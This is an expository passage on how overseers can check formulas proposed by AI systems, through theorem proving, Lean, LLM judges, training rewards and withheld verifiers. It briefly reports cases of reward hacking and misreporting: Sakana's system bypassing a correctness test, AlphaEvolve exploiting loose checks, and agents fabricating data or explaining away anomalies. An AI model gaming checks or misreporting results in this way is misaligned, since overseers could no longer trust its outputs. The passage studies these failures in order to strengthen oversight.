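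An overseer who can't do any of this can still approve the model only for conditions like those in its tests, and watch for signs that a storm falls outside them. Nothing in the noTC forecasts directly showed that they were wrong, but their lowest pressures stopped just below 988 hPa, the lowest pressure in the tropical training data. An overseer who knew that limit could take a forecast of 982 hPa as a sign that the storm might become much stronger than predicted, and ask for a physics-based forecast before anyone decides whether to evacuate.

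## Checking a formula by deriving it from known theory

When nobody can take measurements under the conditions that matter, an overseer can sometimes test a formula against theory. A formula that follows from trusted laws should hold wherever those laws hold, even where there are no data. AI Descartes (Cornelio and colleagues, posted in 2021 and published in *Nature Communications* in 2023) combines symbolic regression with a program that tries to derive formulas from such laws.

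### Measuring the distance from a theory

The user gives AI Descartes a table of data and a list of *axioms*, statements that the program accepts as true. It then works in three steps:

1. Symbolic regression proposes several formulas that fit the data.
2. KeYmaera X, an automated theorem prover, tries to derive each formula from the axioms.
3. If it can't, the program measures how far the formula lies from one that does follow.

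The third step matters because fitted constants are almost never exact. If theory requires 0.1334 and noisy data give 0.1319, the formula can't be derived, but it may still be nearly right. The program first compares the formula with the theory at the data points, then looks for the largest error anywhere in the data's range. Finally, it extends the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten. If the error grows, the formula probably omits that variable or treats it wrongly.

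The axioms determine the period of an orbit for given masses and a given distance, so the prover can check a candidate formula without being given the correct one. It tries to prove that the candidate's value is within, say, 1% of the period the axioms imply. The prover can only confirm or fail to confirm such a statement, so the program finds the size of the error by trying tighter and looser limits.

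### Kepler's third law without the planet's mass

Kepler's third law, in its modern form, gives the period p of an orbit as

p = 2π √(d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)))

where d is the distance between the two bodies and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. Cornelio and colleagues used three sets of real measurements: the eight planets of the solar system, the same planets plus 12 from two other stars, and four pairs of stars that orbit each other. The table shows some of the formulas that the program found. Distances are in AU and masses in solar masses, with periods in thousands of days for planets and in years for stars.

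| Data | Formula for p | Worst error against data | Worst error against theory at the data points | Worst error against theory across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319 d³) | 0.64% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| Planets of three stars | √(0.1319 d³/m₁) | 8.2% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| Pairs of stars | a formula with four terms | 0.15% | 0.50% | prover ran out of time |
| Pairs of stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% | 0.20% |

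None of these formulas can be strictly derived from the theory. The second includes the star's mass but omits the planet's. This hardly matters in the solar system, where even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which shortens its period by about 0.05%. The formula already differs from the theory by 0.52% because its constant is slightly too small, so comparing the two at the data points wouldn't reveal that the planet's mass is missing.

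For two equal stars, the true period is about 29% shorter than the formula gives, because the total mass is twice m₁ and 1/√2 is about 0.71. One of the recorded pairs has masses of 1.33 and 1.41 and is 38.2 AU apart. The formula gives a period of 204 years, but the recorded period is 143 years.

The derivation exposes this omission without any data on pairs of stars. Both bodies circle their common centre of mass, at distances d₁ and d₂ from it, so m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ and d₁ + d₂ = d. Together these give d₂ = d m₁/(m₁ + m₂). Gravity has to supply the force that keeps the planet on its circle:

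G m₁m₂/d² = m₂d₂w²

where w is 2π/p. The planet's mass cancels here, but it comes back through d₂, and the result is w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³, which is Kepler's third law. It would stay out only if d₂ equalled d, which means that the star stands still. A checker who follows the derivation therefore learns which assumption the shorter formula makes and when it will fail.

AI Descartes finds the same problem by extending the data's ranges tenfold. The lightest star in the second dataset has 0.08 solar masses, and the heaviest planet is Jupiter. If a planet of ten Jupiter masses orbited that star, the formula's period would be about 5% too long, ten times the worst error within the original range. The program flags both masses, since making the star ten times lighter has the same effect. The factor of ten is arbitrary, though. Even a planet of ten Jupiter masses would shorten the period by only 0.5%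 if it orbited the Sun, about as much as the error in the constant.

Comparing a formula with theory can also reveal errors in the data. The 8.2% error in the second row comes from one planet of the star TRAPPIST-1. The planet's period should be about 20.4 days at its listed distance, but the listed period is 18.8 days. The star's six other planets fit the theory, so the listed distance for this one is probably wrong.

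For the pairs of stars, an overseer who chose the best fit would have picked the formula with four terms, one of which subtracts m₁³m₂². This formula would give a negative period if the heaviest star in the data were twice as massive. The formula in the last row fits the data less closely but is much nearer to the theory.

### Moving clocks and gas on a surface

Einstein's theory of relativity predicts that a moving clock runs slow. Cornelio and colleagues gave AI Descartes seven measurements from atomic clocks at speeds up to 36 m/s, where the clock slows by less than one part in 100 trillion. The system found −0.00563v² (in units of 10⁻¹⁵, with v in metres per second) rather than Einstein's exact formula. Its prover confirmed that this stays within 2% of the theory up to a third of the speed of light, nearly three million times the highest speed in the data. Another candidate, v/(1 + 0.00689v)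 − v, fits the measurements slightly better but underestimates the slowing by 27% at 100 m/s.

This guarantee depends on relativity being correct. Cornelio and colleagues also tried a Newtonian axiom, in which light gains speed from a moving source. The resulting axioms are consistent with one another, but they imply that moving clocks keep normal time. A checker who had only these axioms would have rejected the better formula. The researchers instead rejected the axioms, because every formula that fit the measurements was far from the axioms' predictions.

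The last test was Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface. The surface has a fixed number of sites, each able to hold one molecule. Molecules arrive at a rate proportional to the pressure p and the number of free sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites. Setting the two rates equal gives q = p/(c₁p + c₂), where q is the amount of gas on the surface and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

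The constants depend on the material, so the axioms can't determine their values. The program therefore replaces the fitted numbers with letters and has the prover search for positive constants that make the formula true at every pressure. These constants give a formula much less freedom than the ones that defeat a unit check, because the form of the law still has to follow from the axioms.

Cornelio and colleagues also checked five rules about how q should behave. q must be zero at zero pressure, positive at any other pressure, and never fall as the pressure rises. Its slope at zero pressure must be positive and finite, and it must level off at high pressure.

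| Gas and surface | Formula for q | Worst error against data | Prover's result | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane on mica | (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p) | 4.9% | ran out of time | 2 of 5 |
| Methane on mica | p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) | 12.6% | derivable | 5 of 5 |
| Isobutane on silicalite | p/(0.709p + 0.157) | 51% | derivable | 5 of 5 |
| Isobutane on silicalite | (1.74p² + 7.61p)/(p² + 9.29p + 0.129) | 10.0% | ran out of time | 5 of 5 |

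The first formula fits the data well but gives a negative amount of gas at pressures below about 0.41, which are outside the measured range. The third follows from Langmuir's axioms but is wrong by up to 51%, because the theory with one kind of site doesn't describe this material well. The fourth has the form that Langmuir's theory gives for a surface with two kinds of site.

Of the 14 formulas that Cornelio and colleagues list for the two gases, the prover derived two, rejected three and ran out of time on nine. Mathematica, an algebra program, checked all 14 against the five rules. Four formulas met every rule. The prover had derived two of them, and the researchers derived the other two by hand from the theory with two kinds of site. In this small test, checking limits and slopes led to the same accepted formulas as a full derivation and was much easier.

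### Searching with data and axioms together

AI Descartes uses theory only after it has a list of candidate formulas, so it can't find the right formula if the list doesn't include it. In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) build the axioms into the search itself.

In the simplest case, AI Hilbert writes every axiom as a polynomial that equals zero. If A = 0 and B = 0, then any multiple of A plus any multiple of B is also zero. For example, adding x − y = 0 and y − z = 0 gives x − z = 0. The program simultaneously looks for a law and the multipliers that produce it from the axioms. It minimises the law's error on the data plus a penalty for any part of the law that the multipliers don't account for. If nothing is left over, the multipliers are a proof that anyone can check by multiplying out.

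With a complete set of axioms, AI Hilbert can derive a formula without data. It derived the formula for the power that two orbiting masses lose through gravitational waves, a formula that AI Feynman had failed to find from data. Solving the problem took less than seven seconds, but setting it up took four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory.

Data can make up for missing axioms. Cory-Wright and colleagues removed axioms from the Kepler problem and counted how many noise-free simulated measurements the program needed to find the correct formula. It needed 46 with only the centre-of-mass axiom missing and 71 with no axioms. With fewer measurements, it returned incorrect formulas that matched its data to within a total error of 0.00001.

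Contradictory axioms are more dangerous because they imply every formula, so a derivation check would pass every candidate. For example, x = 1 and x = 2 together imply 1 = 0, from which any formula follows. AI Hilbert avoids this problem by limiting how many axioms a proof may use and choosing the subset whose law best fits the data.

Cory-Wright and colleagues tested this by adding the formula without the planet's mass to the five correct axioms for Kepler's law, as a sixth axiom. They gave the program the data on pairs of stars and let it use at most five of the six axioms. It dropped the false one and derived the full law. In a similar test on moving clocks, the program kept the relativistic axiom about light, dropped the Newtonian one and found Einstein's exact formula, which AI Descartes had not found from the same measurements.

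The researchers made both tests easier by setting the limit to the number of true axioms. In the clock test, they also told the program that it had to drop one of two particular axioms. A user who doesn't know how many axioms are false would have to try several limits and compare the results. The method also depends on data from conditions where the false axiom fails. Data from only the solar system's planets would have given the program little basis for rejecting the formula that leaves out the planet's mass.

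Neither system can handle much of physics. AI Hilbert can't easily express derivatives, integrals or limits, and KeYmaera X supports differential equations in time but not in space. As a result, neither can check the equation for laser-made patterns.

### Choosing the axioms

The natural sciences have no agreed axioms, and even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity don't fit together. Cornelio and colleagues therefore conclude in their 2025 review that the methods behind recent AI successes in mathematics don't carry over broadly to scientific discovery.

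Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, reply in effect that nobody needs axioms for all of physics. A checker can start from the equations for one system and prove what follows from them. This seems right for vetting single formulas, because the derivation of Kepler's law uses only six equations and the requirement that masses and distances be positive.

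However, this check works only if those equations are already known. Kepler published his third law in 1619, 68 years before the theory that explains it, so no one could have checked it by deriving it. The axioms can also be wrong, as mirror symmetry was for beta decay.

### Physics in Lean

Language models are making derivations much easier. The 2025 review by Cornelio and colleagues describes a small invented set of axioms from which GPT-5 derived the right formula and GPT-4 did not. Models can also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Krippendorf and colleagues put at 13 million lines. Since even very long proofs can now be checked, the weak point of a derivation is its axioms and definitions.

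Putting physics into Lean has already exposed errors. Krippendorf and colleagues mention a widely cited 2006 paper on theories with two kinds of Higgs field. The paper's condition for such a theory to be stable missed some edge cases.

They also give a short example of what Lean can't check. It defines a particle with a positive mass m and a velocity v, defines its kinetic energy as ½mv², and proves that this energy is never negative. If someone forgot the ½, Lean would still accept the same proof, because mv² is never negative either, even though it isn't the kinetic energy.

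One remedy is to prove further facts that must hold if the definition is right, such as known special cases, symmetries and limits. For kinetic energy, a good fact to prove is that it grows at a rate equal to force times velocity. If the definition left out the ½, the rate would be twice as large and the proof would fail. Krippendorf and colleagues report that many physics projects accept a definition only after someone has proved facts like these.

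Translation errors can be much harder to spot than a missing ½. *FormalScience* (2026) collects cases in which the meaning of a physics statement changed in translation to Lean. One involves the product ½(q − ip)(q + ip) from quantum mechanics, where q and p are the operators for position and momentum. The order in which operators are multiplied matters, but the Lean version declares q and p as ordinary complex numbers, which can be multiplied in any order. In suitable units, the operators give ½(q² + p²) − ½, while the numbers give ½(q² + p²). The ½ by which they differ corresponds to the lowest energy that a vibrating quantum system can have. Lean accepts the version with numbers because its algebra is correct.

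Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is still weaker at choosing definitions than at proving theorems. It may define only a special case of the intended object, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. Sometimes a theorem is named after a physical law, but its proof only unpacks a definition that already contains the law. They add that AI now produces large amounts of Lean code whose definitions no human has checked.

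Shared libraries can reduce this risk, because many people use and test the same definitions. Physlib is one such library for physics. *Lean4Physics* (2025) describes another, which builds the seven base units into Lean so that a proof can track them. *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) cites Lean projects on chemical reactors and control theory.

Contradictory axioms are a danger in Lean too. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against adding physical laws as general axioms, because an incompatible pair could undermine every later result. They prefer to state the laws as conditions of each theorem. A theorem with contradictory conditions is still true but applies to no actual case, so a checker should ask for at least one example that meets all the conditions.

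Once Lean has checked a proof, an overseer only has to read the statement, its conditions and the definitions behind them. For Kepler's law that would be about a page, which a physicist could review in an afternoon.

Such a statement can also set a limit on an approximation's error. Newton's laws don't imply √(d³/m₁), but they do imply that the period it gives is at most 0.05% too long if the planet has at most a thousandth of the star's mass. An overseer could approve the formula with that condition attached, so that readers know not to use it for a pair of stars.

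## Language models as judges, and checks used as training rewards

Unit checks, symmetry tests and proofs apply only the rules that somebody has written down. An overseer can't use them to decide which of fifty valid formulas deserves a week in the laboratory. Developers have tried to automate more of this work by having an LLM judge the finished formulas, or by building checks into the search itself so that it produces fewer bad ones.

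### Deciding whether two formulas are the same

The simplest task for an LLM judge is to compare a proposed formula with a known answer, as in NewtonBench. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o this way in *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark of 239 problems designed so that a language model can't just recall the answer. For 111 of the problems, they solved a known physics law for a different variable. For example, Newton's law of gravitation could become a formula for distance, r = √(G m₁m₂/F). The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴) in an equation for the speed of a chemical reaction.

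GPT-4o compares the two formulas with their constants removed. Two of the researchers graded 130 problems, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 94.6%. That is good, but most of the formulas in the benchmark's results are wrong, so a judge that rejected every formula would probably also have agreed with people most of the time.

Ignoring constants can also hide faults. In the ecosystem model that exploded, the sign of one coefficient determined whether a population levelled off or grew to infinity, so a judge that drops the sign along with the number can't detect the fault.

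The best system in 2025 found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged laws, using language models that are now long out of date. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.2% (38 of 111 problems) for its program PiT-PO and 30.6% (34 problems) for the older LLM-SR, both with the same small Llama model. If the judge disagrees with people as often as it did in the original sample, it would misgrade about six problems, so a four-problem lead is weak evidence on its own. But PiT-PO also led in all four fields that make up the other 128 problems.

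The same results show that a formula can fit the data well and still have the wrong structure. On the materials science problems, 92% of PiT-PO's formulas stayed within 10% of the true value at every test point, but only 12% had the right form.

*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement, but in numerical accuracy. With a small Llama model, its program's predictions were within 1% of the true values on 48.3% of the problems with invented terms, averaged over the four fields, compared with 25.8% for the best earlier method. This measure ignores the worst 5% of predictions, and the scores average results on training and validation data. Neither program ran on a frontier model in these tests, so the scores don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

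### Correct answers marked wrong

Fixed rules for comparing formulas can be much less reliable than an LLM judge. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, scores an answer by how many edits would turn it into the reference answer. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), even though this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks. The grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at each of these questions. The physicists found only 12 real errors by the model.

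| Benchmark | Flawed question or reference answer | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use rule-based graders, which made 88 of the 95 grading mistakes. The other two benchmarks use LLM judges for at least part of the grading. GPT-5.6-Sol's measured score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90% after Ansari and colleagues removed flawed questions and switched to an LLM judge.

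The sample exaggerates how bad the benchmarks are, because a question that a strong model fails every time is more likely than usual to be faulty. The review of these four benchmarks also covered only rejected answers, so it couldn't find wrong answers that a grader had accepted. An overseer should worry more about those, because a wrongly accepted model goes into use.

In some of its remaining errors, the model applied a result where it doesn't hold. One question allowed a limiting case in which electrons can't move between the sites of a crystal. The material can't be a superconductor in that limit, but the model accepted the claim that it was one in all four attempts. In another question, a projectile explodes in flight, and in all four attempts the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments land. That rule describes a single moment, and the fragments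 can land at different times. A language model with these weaknesses could make the same mistakes when used as a judge.

### Ranking laws of tumour growth

An overseer with a new law has no reference answer, so the judge has to rank candidates on their merits. Lu and Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tumor-Growth Law Discovery from Sparse Data*, tested this on simulated tumours that follow the Gompertz law,

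dV/dt = 0.5 V log(20/V)

where V is the tumour's volume. Growth is slow at first, fastest at a volume of about 7.4, and slows to a stop at 20. Their main tests used six noisy measurements taken three time units apart, starting at a volume of 0.1.

By the last three measurements, the tumour is close to its final size, where many growth laws look alike. Lu and Wang give dV/dt = log(C − V) as an example. With C = 21, growth also stops at 20. The table compares the two laws without noise.

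| Time | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, Gompertz law | 0.1 | 6.1 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| Volume, log(21 − V) | 0.1 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

Only the measurement at time 3 clearly separates the two laws, and with 20% noise the gap there is about twice the typical error. But the laws differ greatly for small tumours. At a volume of 0.1, the rival law's growth rate is more than 11 times the true rate, and it is still above zero when the tumour has no volume.

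On 30 simulated datasets with 8% noise, PySR chose a formula of the wrong form 29 times. Picking the candidate with the lowest training error instead gave the right form only three times.

Lu and Wang then examined six rankings by a language model, one for each noise level from 0 to 30%. For each ranking, the model received the measurements and 20 to 27 formulas, with each formula's complexity and training error. The table compares the model's top choice with the formula that had the lowest training error. The forecast error is in units of volume, and the law error measures how far a formula's growth rates are from the true ones.

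| Noise | Forecast error: language model / lowest training error | Law error: language model / lowest training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.139 / 0.123 | 0.330 / 0.123 |
| 5% | 0.289 / 0.526 | 0.177 / 0.091 |
| 10% | 0.815 / 0.815 | 0.235 / 0.235 |
| 15% | 2.125 / 1.296 | 0.346 / 0.329 |
| 20% | 3.532 / 1.549 | 0.400 / 0.355 |
| 30% | 4.206 / 4.206 | 0.397 / 0.397 |

The language model's choice gave a better forecast in one case but never came closer to the true law. In two cases both methods chose the same formula.

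Six cases are far too few to say how good such judges are in general, and they aren't independent, because they share a random seed and a method of generating candidates. Nobody recorded which language model produced the rankings. None of the 145 candidates had the Gompertz form, so the model could not have ranked the right law first. The prompt also told the model to put robustness ahead of fit and forbade it to simulate anything, which ruled out the most useful check.

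The model's explanations are more worrying than its scores. In one, it criticised formulas for breaking down at certain volumes between 15.5 and 25.5, but those numbers were the times the forecast covered. In another, it described a formula as giving negative growth at low volumes, where the growth is positive. A short program could have caught the second mistake by evaluating the formula.

### Judges that rarely give low marks

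A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared LLM judges with working scientists. In it, 6,749 scientists who had written preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry or social science rated hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in their own papers. They rated each hypothesis on its novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on whether they would pursue it.

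Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same instructions and nine-point scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. A correlation of 0.35 means that one set of ratings accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

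Two of the models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36. This matters to an overseer because the formulas under review also come from AI systems.

The scientists' ratings don't show which hypotheses were correct, however. The survey didn't test that, and the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own work. A smaller model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings agreed with the scientists better than human reviewers agreed with one another, so part of the low correlation probably comes from disagreement among the experts. The study also didn't cover equations, where a judge has more to check.

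A well-written explanation can make a bad result harder for any judge to reject. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave AI agents 33 research tasks with hidden problems. One task included measurements of how fast a flame spreads at different pressures. The speed should fall steadily as pressure rises, but at about 82 kPa the data jump from 19.5 to 32.5 cm/s.

The agent, running on Moonshot's Kimi, noticed the jump. It then split the data at 82 kPa, fitted a curve to the clean part with an R² of 0.9991, and reported "two distinct combustion regimes". It gave four physical explanations for them but never considered measurement error.

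An unexpected result can be real, as it was for beta decay, so the agent was right not to delete the jump. But it should have asked for a repeat measurement. An LLM judge that read only the report would see an excellent fit and a detailed explanation. The judge would need the raw data and the rule that flame speed falls with pressure to find the problem, and a simple program could apply that rule instead.

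Kimi did worst of the seven models in the study, with misconduct in 12 of the 33 tasks, compared with one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All seven invented data when a task supplied an empty data file, though some disclosed it.

### Putting checks into the search

A judge sees a formula only after the search has finished. PiT-PO applies its checks during the search and uses the results to train the language model that proposes the formulas. In each round, the model proposes a batch of equations and a program fits their constants. Each equation then receives a reward:

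reward = −α log(error) − λ × length − penalties

The error is the mean squared error on the data, and α and λ set how much fit and brevity count. PiT-PO also penalizes unbalanced units, functions that aren't smooth, and violations of the particular field's rules. For a model of turbulent flow, one such rule is that the turbulent stresses must vanish at a wall. After scoring the equations, PiT-PO adjusts the language model so that equations with high rewards become more likely.

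The penalties apply only once the error falls below a threshold, because a promising equation may start out with bad units, like the force law (1 + q)E. The formula penalizes breaking the physical rules but doesn't forbid it, although Wang and colleagues describe them as a hard constraint. If α is 1 and the penalty is 3, an equation with unbalanced units beats an equally long valid one when its squared error is more than about 20 (e³) times smaller.

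PiT-PO also penalises terms whose coefficients are small compared with the others, on the assumption that they are redundant. But a coefficient's size depends on the units. Changing a length from metres to kilometres multiplies the coefficient of its square by a million, so an essential term can look redundant in one set of units and not in another, unless the program rescales the variables first.

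The checks seem to help. When Wang and colleagues removed the physical penalties, the errors grew, especially outside the training range. They also used PiT-PO to find a formula for turbulent flow over a row of hills and put it into a standard flow simulator. The results were closer to a detailed simulation than those from LLM-SR or the usual engineering model.

Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik (2025), in *Knowledge Integration for Physics-informed Symbolic Regression Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*, put a judge's opinion into the search instead. Their program minimises

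w₁ × error + w₂ × length + w₃ × (1 − judge's score)

where the weights add up to 1. The judge is a small language model that rates each equation from 0 to 1 on its units, simplicity and realism, and the program averages the three ratings.

They tested three judges with three search programs on textbook laws for a falling ball, an oscillating spring and a fading wave. With PySR and the Mistral judge, the R² for the falling ball rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and a score for how closely the formula's structure matched the true law rose from 0.81 to 0.99. But with another search program, gplearn, this structure score fell slightly with all three judges, although the fit improved.

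In a further test, half of the prompts contained the true equation. Most runs with those prompts scored a perfect 1.00 for structure, but a researcher looking for a new law wouldn't have the true equation to put in the prompt. Several formulas with perfect structure scores reached an R² of only 0.97 or 0.98, although the exact law should reach about 0.9999 on data with 1% noise. Their constants may have been wrong, or the structure score may miss some differences from the true equation.

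A language model is also a poor choice for checking units. The basic version of the prompt gives it only the equation, so it has to guess from the letters what each variable means. A program that has the units can check exactly whether they balance. The paper itself prints the spring law with (k/m)t inside the cosine in one place and √(k/m) t in another, where k is the stiffness and m the mass, and only the second version has balanced units.

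### When passing a check stops being evidence

Building a check into the search changes what a pass means. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one bad formula in a hundred. If someone proposes a single formula without regard to the check, a pass is good evidence. If a search tries 1,000 bad formulas and keeps whatever passes, it will find about ten, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99.99%. The final formula has passed, but so would the best of a thousand bad ones. (This assumes that the check's mistakes are independent from one formula to the next.)

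Training on the check can be worse than random trial and error, because it steers the search towards wrong answers that the check accepts. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that rewrote code to run faster on graphics processors. The company later acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it bypass the correctness test. Later that year, Terence Tao and three colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for evolving code, exploited loose checks in mathematical problems, such as a condition tested only at sample points. The false solution to the laser-pattern equation can pass for the same reason.

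Both cases show a problem similar to that of the AI agents that kept revising their models to lower the training error and ended up with worse predictions, although neither case involved a scientific law fitted to measurements.

Exact checks, by contrast, can't be fooled by more searching. If a program computes the units correctly and doesn't let constants absorb a mismatch, no formula with unbalanced units will pass. But an overseer loses some evidence when the search enforces the check. Balanced units are a mild sign that a formula has captured something real if the search ignored units, but if the search allowed only balanced formulas, they are no evidence that the rest of the formula is right.

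Applying a reliable rule during the search is usually worthwhile. SYMLANG's rules, for example, saved time and raised its success rate. A check that comes only at the end, as in AI Descartes, can't help if the search never proposed the right formula. An LLM judge is less suited to guiding the search, because its mistakes are frequent and hard to predict, and a long search has many chances to encounter them.

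Using a check sparingly may do little harm. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes terms for an equation, and the program keeps the six whose removal would most increase the error on a validation set. The same set guides the rest of the search. Saveliev and colleagues report that this didn't cause overfitting. But by default their search makes at most about 150 equations, so it has few chances to find one that fits the validation set by luck.

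They also tried letting a second language model choose which terms to keep, but made the fixed rule the default because a model can hallucinate a reason to drop a useful term. Their strongest evidence was a laboratory experiment that supported a link the program had suggested between DNA methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, and pauses in the copying of genes.

### Keeping the final check away from the agent

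*ALDER* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into the program. A language-model agent proposes an equation, and a separate optimiser fits its coefficients. A verifier then tests the result on data withheld from the agent, including data from changed conditions where these are available. If the equation fails, the agent receives only a broad category of failure, not the score or the data. The program can then run a new experiment, and the agent revises the equation. If no equation passes within the budget, ALDER returns no model.

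One test used a simulated robot that pulls a cube with a tool. The agent's first equation fitted the demonstrations but failed the verifier's test. Under that equation, the tool moved the cube only within a narrow band of positions. ALDER then tried a cube at 10 cm, where the equation predicted no movement, and the cube moved almost fully with the tool. The agent replaced the band with a single cut-off, and the new equation passed. ALDER found a model that passed in all five runs, while agents that could revise their equations but not run experiments never did.

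ALDER prioritizes experiments on which its candidate equations disagree. When the candidates already included the right equation, it found that equation after an average of 1.2 experiments, compared with 3.5 when experiments were chosen at random. However, on 60 problems where the agent had to construct the equation itself, it recovered 85% of the laws with either ALDER's choices or random ones. Disagreement doesn't help when every candidate has the same gap, as with Cang's hidden peak. ALDER's selection rule also gives weight to unfamiliar conditions, which should reduce this problem.

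The verifier rejected every model in tests where Cao and colleagues had withheld a necessary term or variable, and accepted every complete model. It also became stricter as measurements got worse. With 10% noise in the force readings, it accepted a model in only 42.5% of the simulated worlds, but the accepted models were almost as accurate as those built without noise. The drawback is that the robot did nothing in the other worlds.

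A model that the verifier accepts can still be inaccurate under some conditions. In a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block, the verifier accepted four of five models. Under changed conditions, the five models' squared error averaged 42% of the variance. The reported spread between runs implies that the average for the four accepted models was at least about 33%. That would be far too much error for some uses, so the overseer has to set the pass mark to suit the intended use.

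Hiding the data slows the leak of information but doesn't stop it, because the agent learns something from every rejection. Even an agent that learned nothing would have an 18% chance of getting a bad model accepted if it submitted 20 of them to a check that wrongly accepts one in a hundred. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that reusing validation data can lead to overfitting, and they keep a separate set of test data that they don't use to build or accept models. An overseer can likewise save one set of measurements for a single test at the end, and can also limit the number of submissions.
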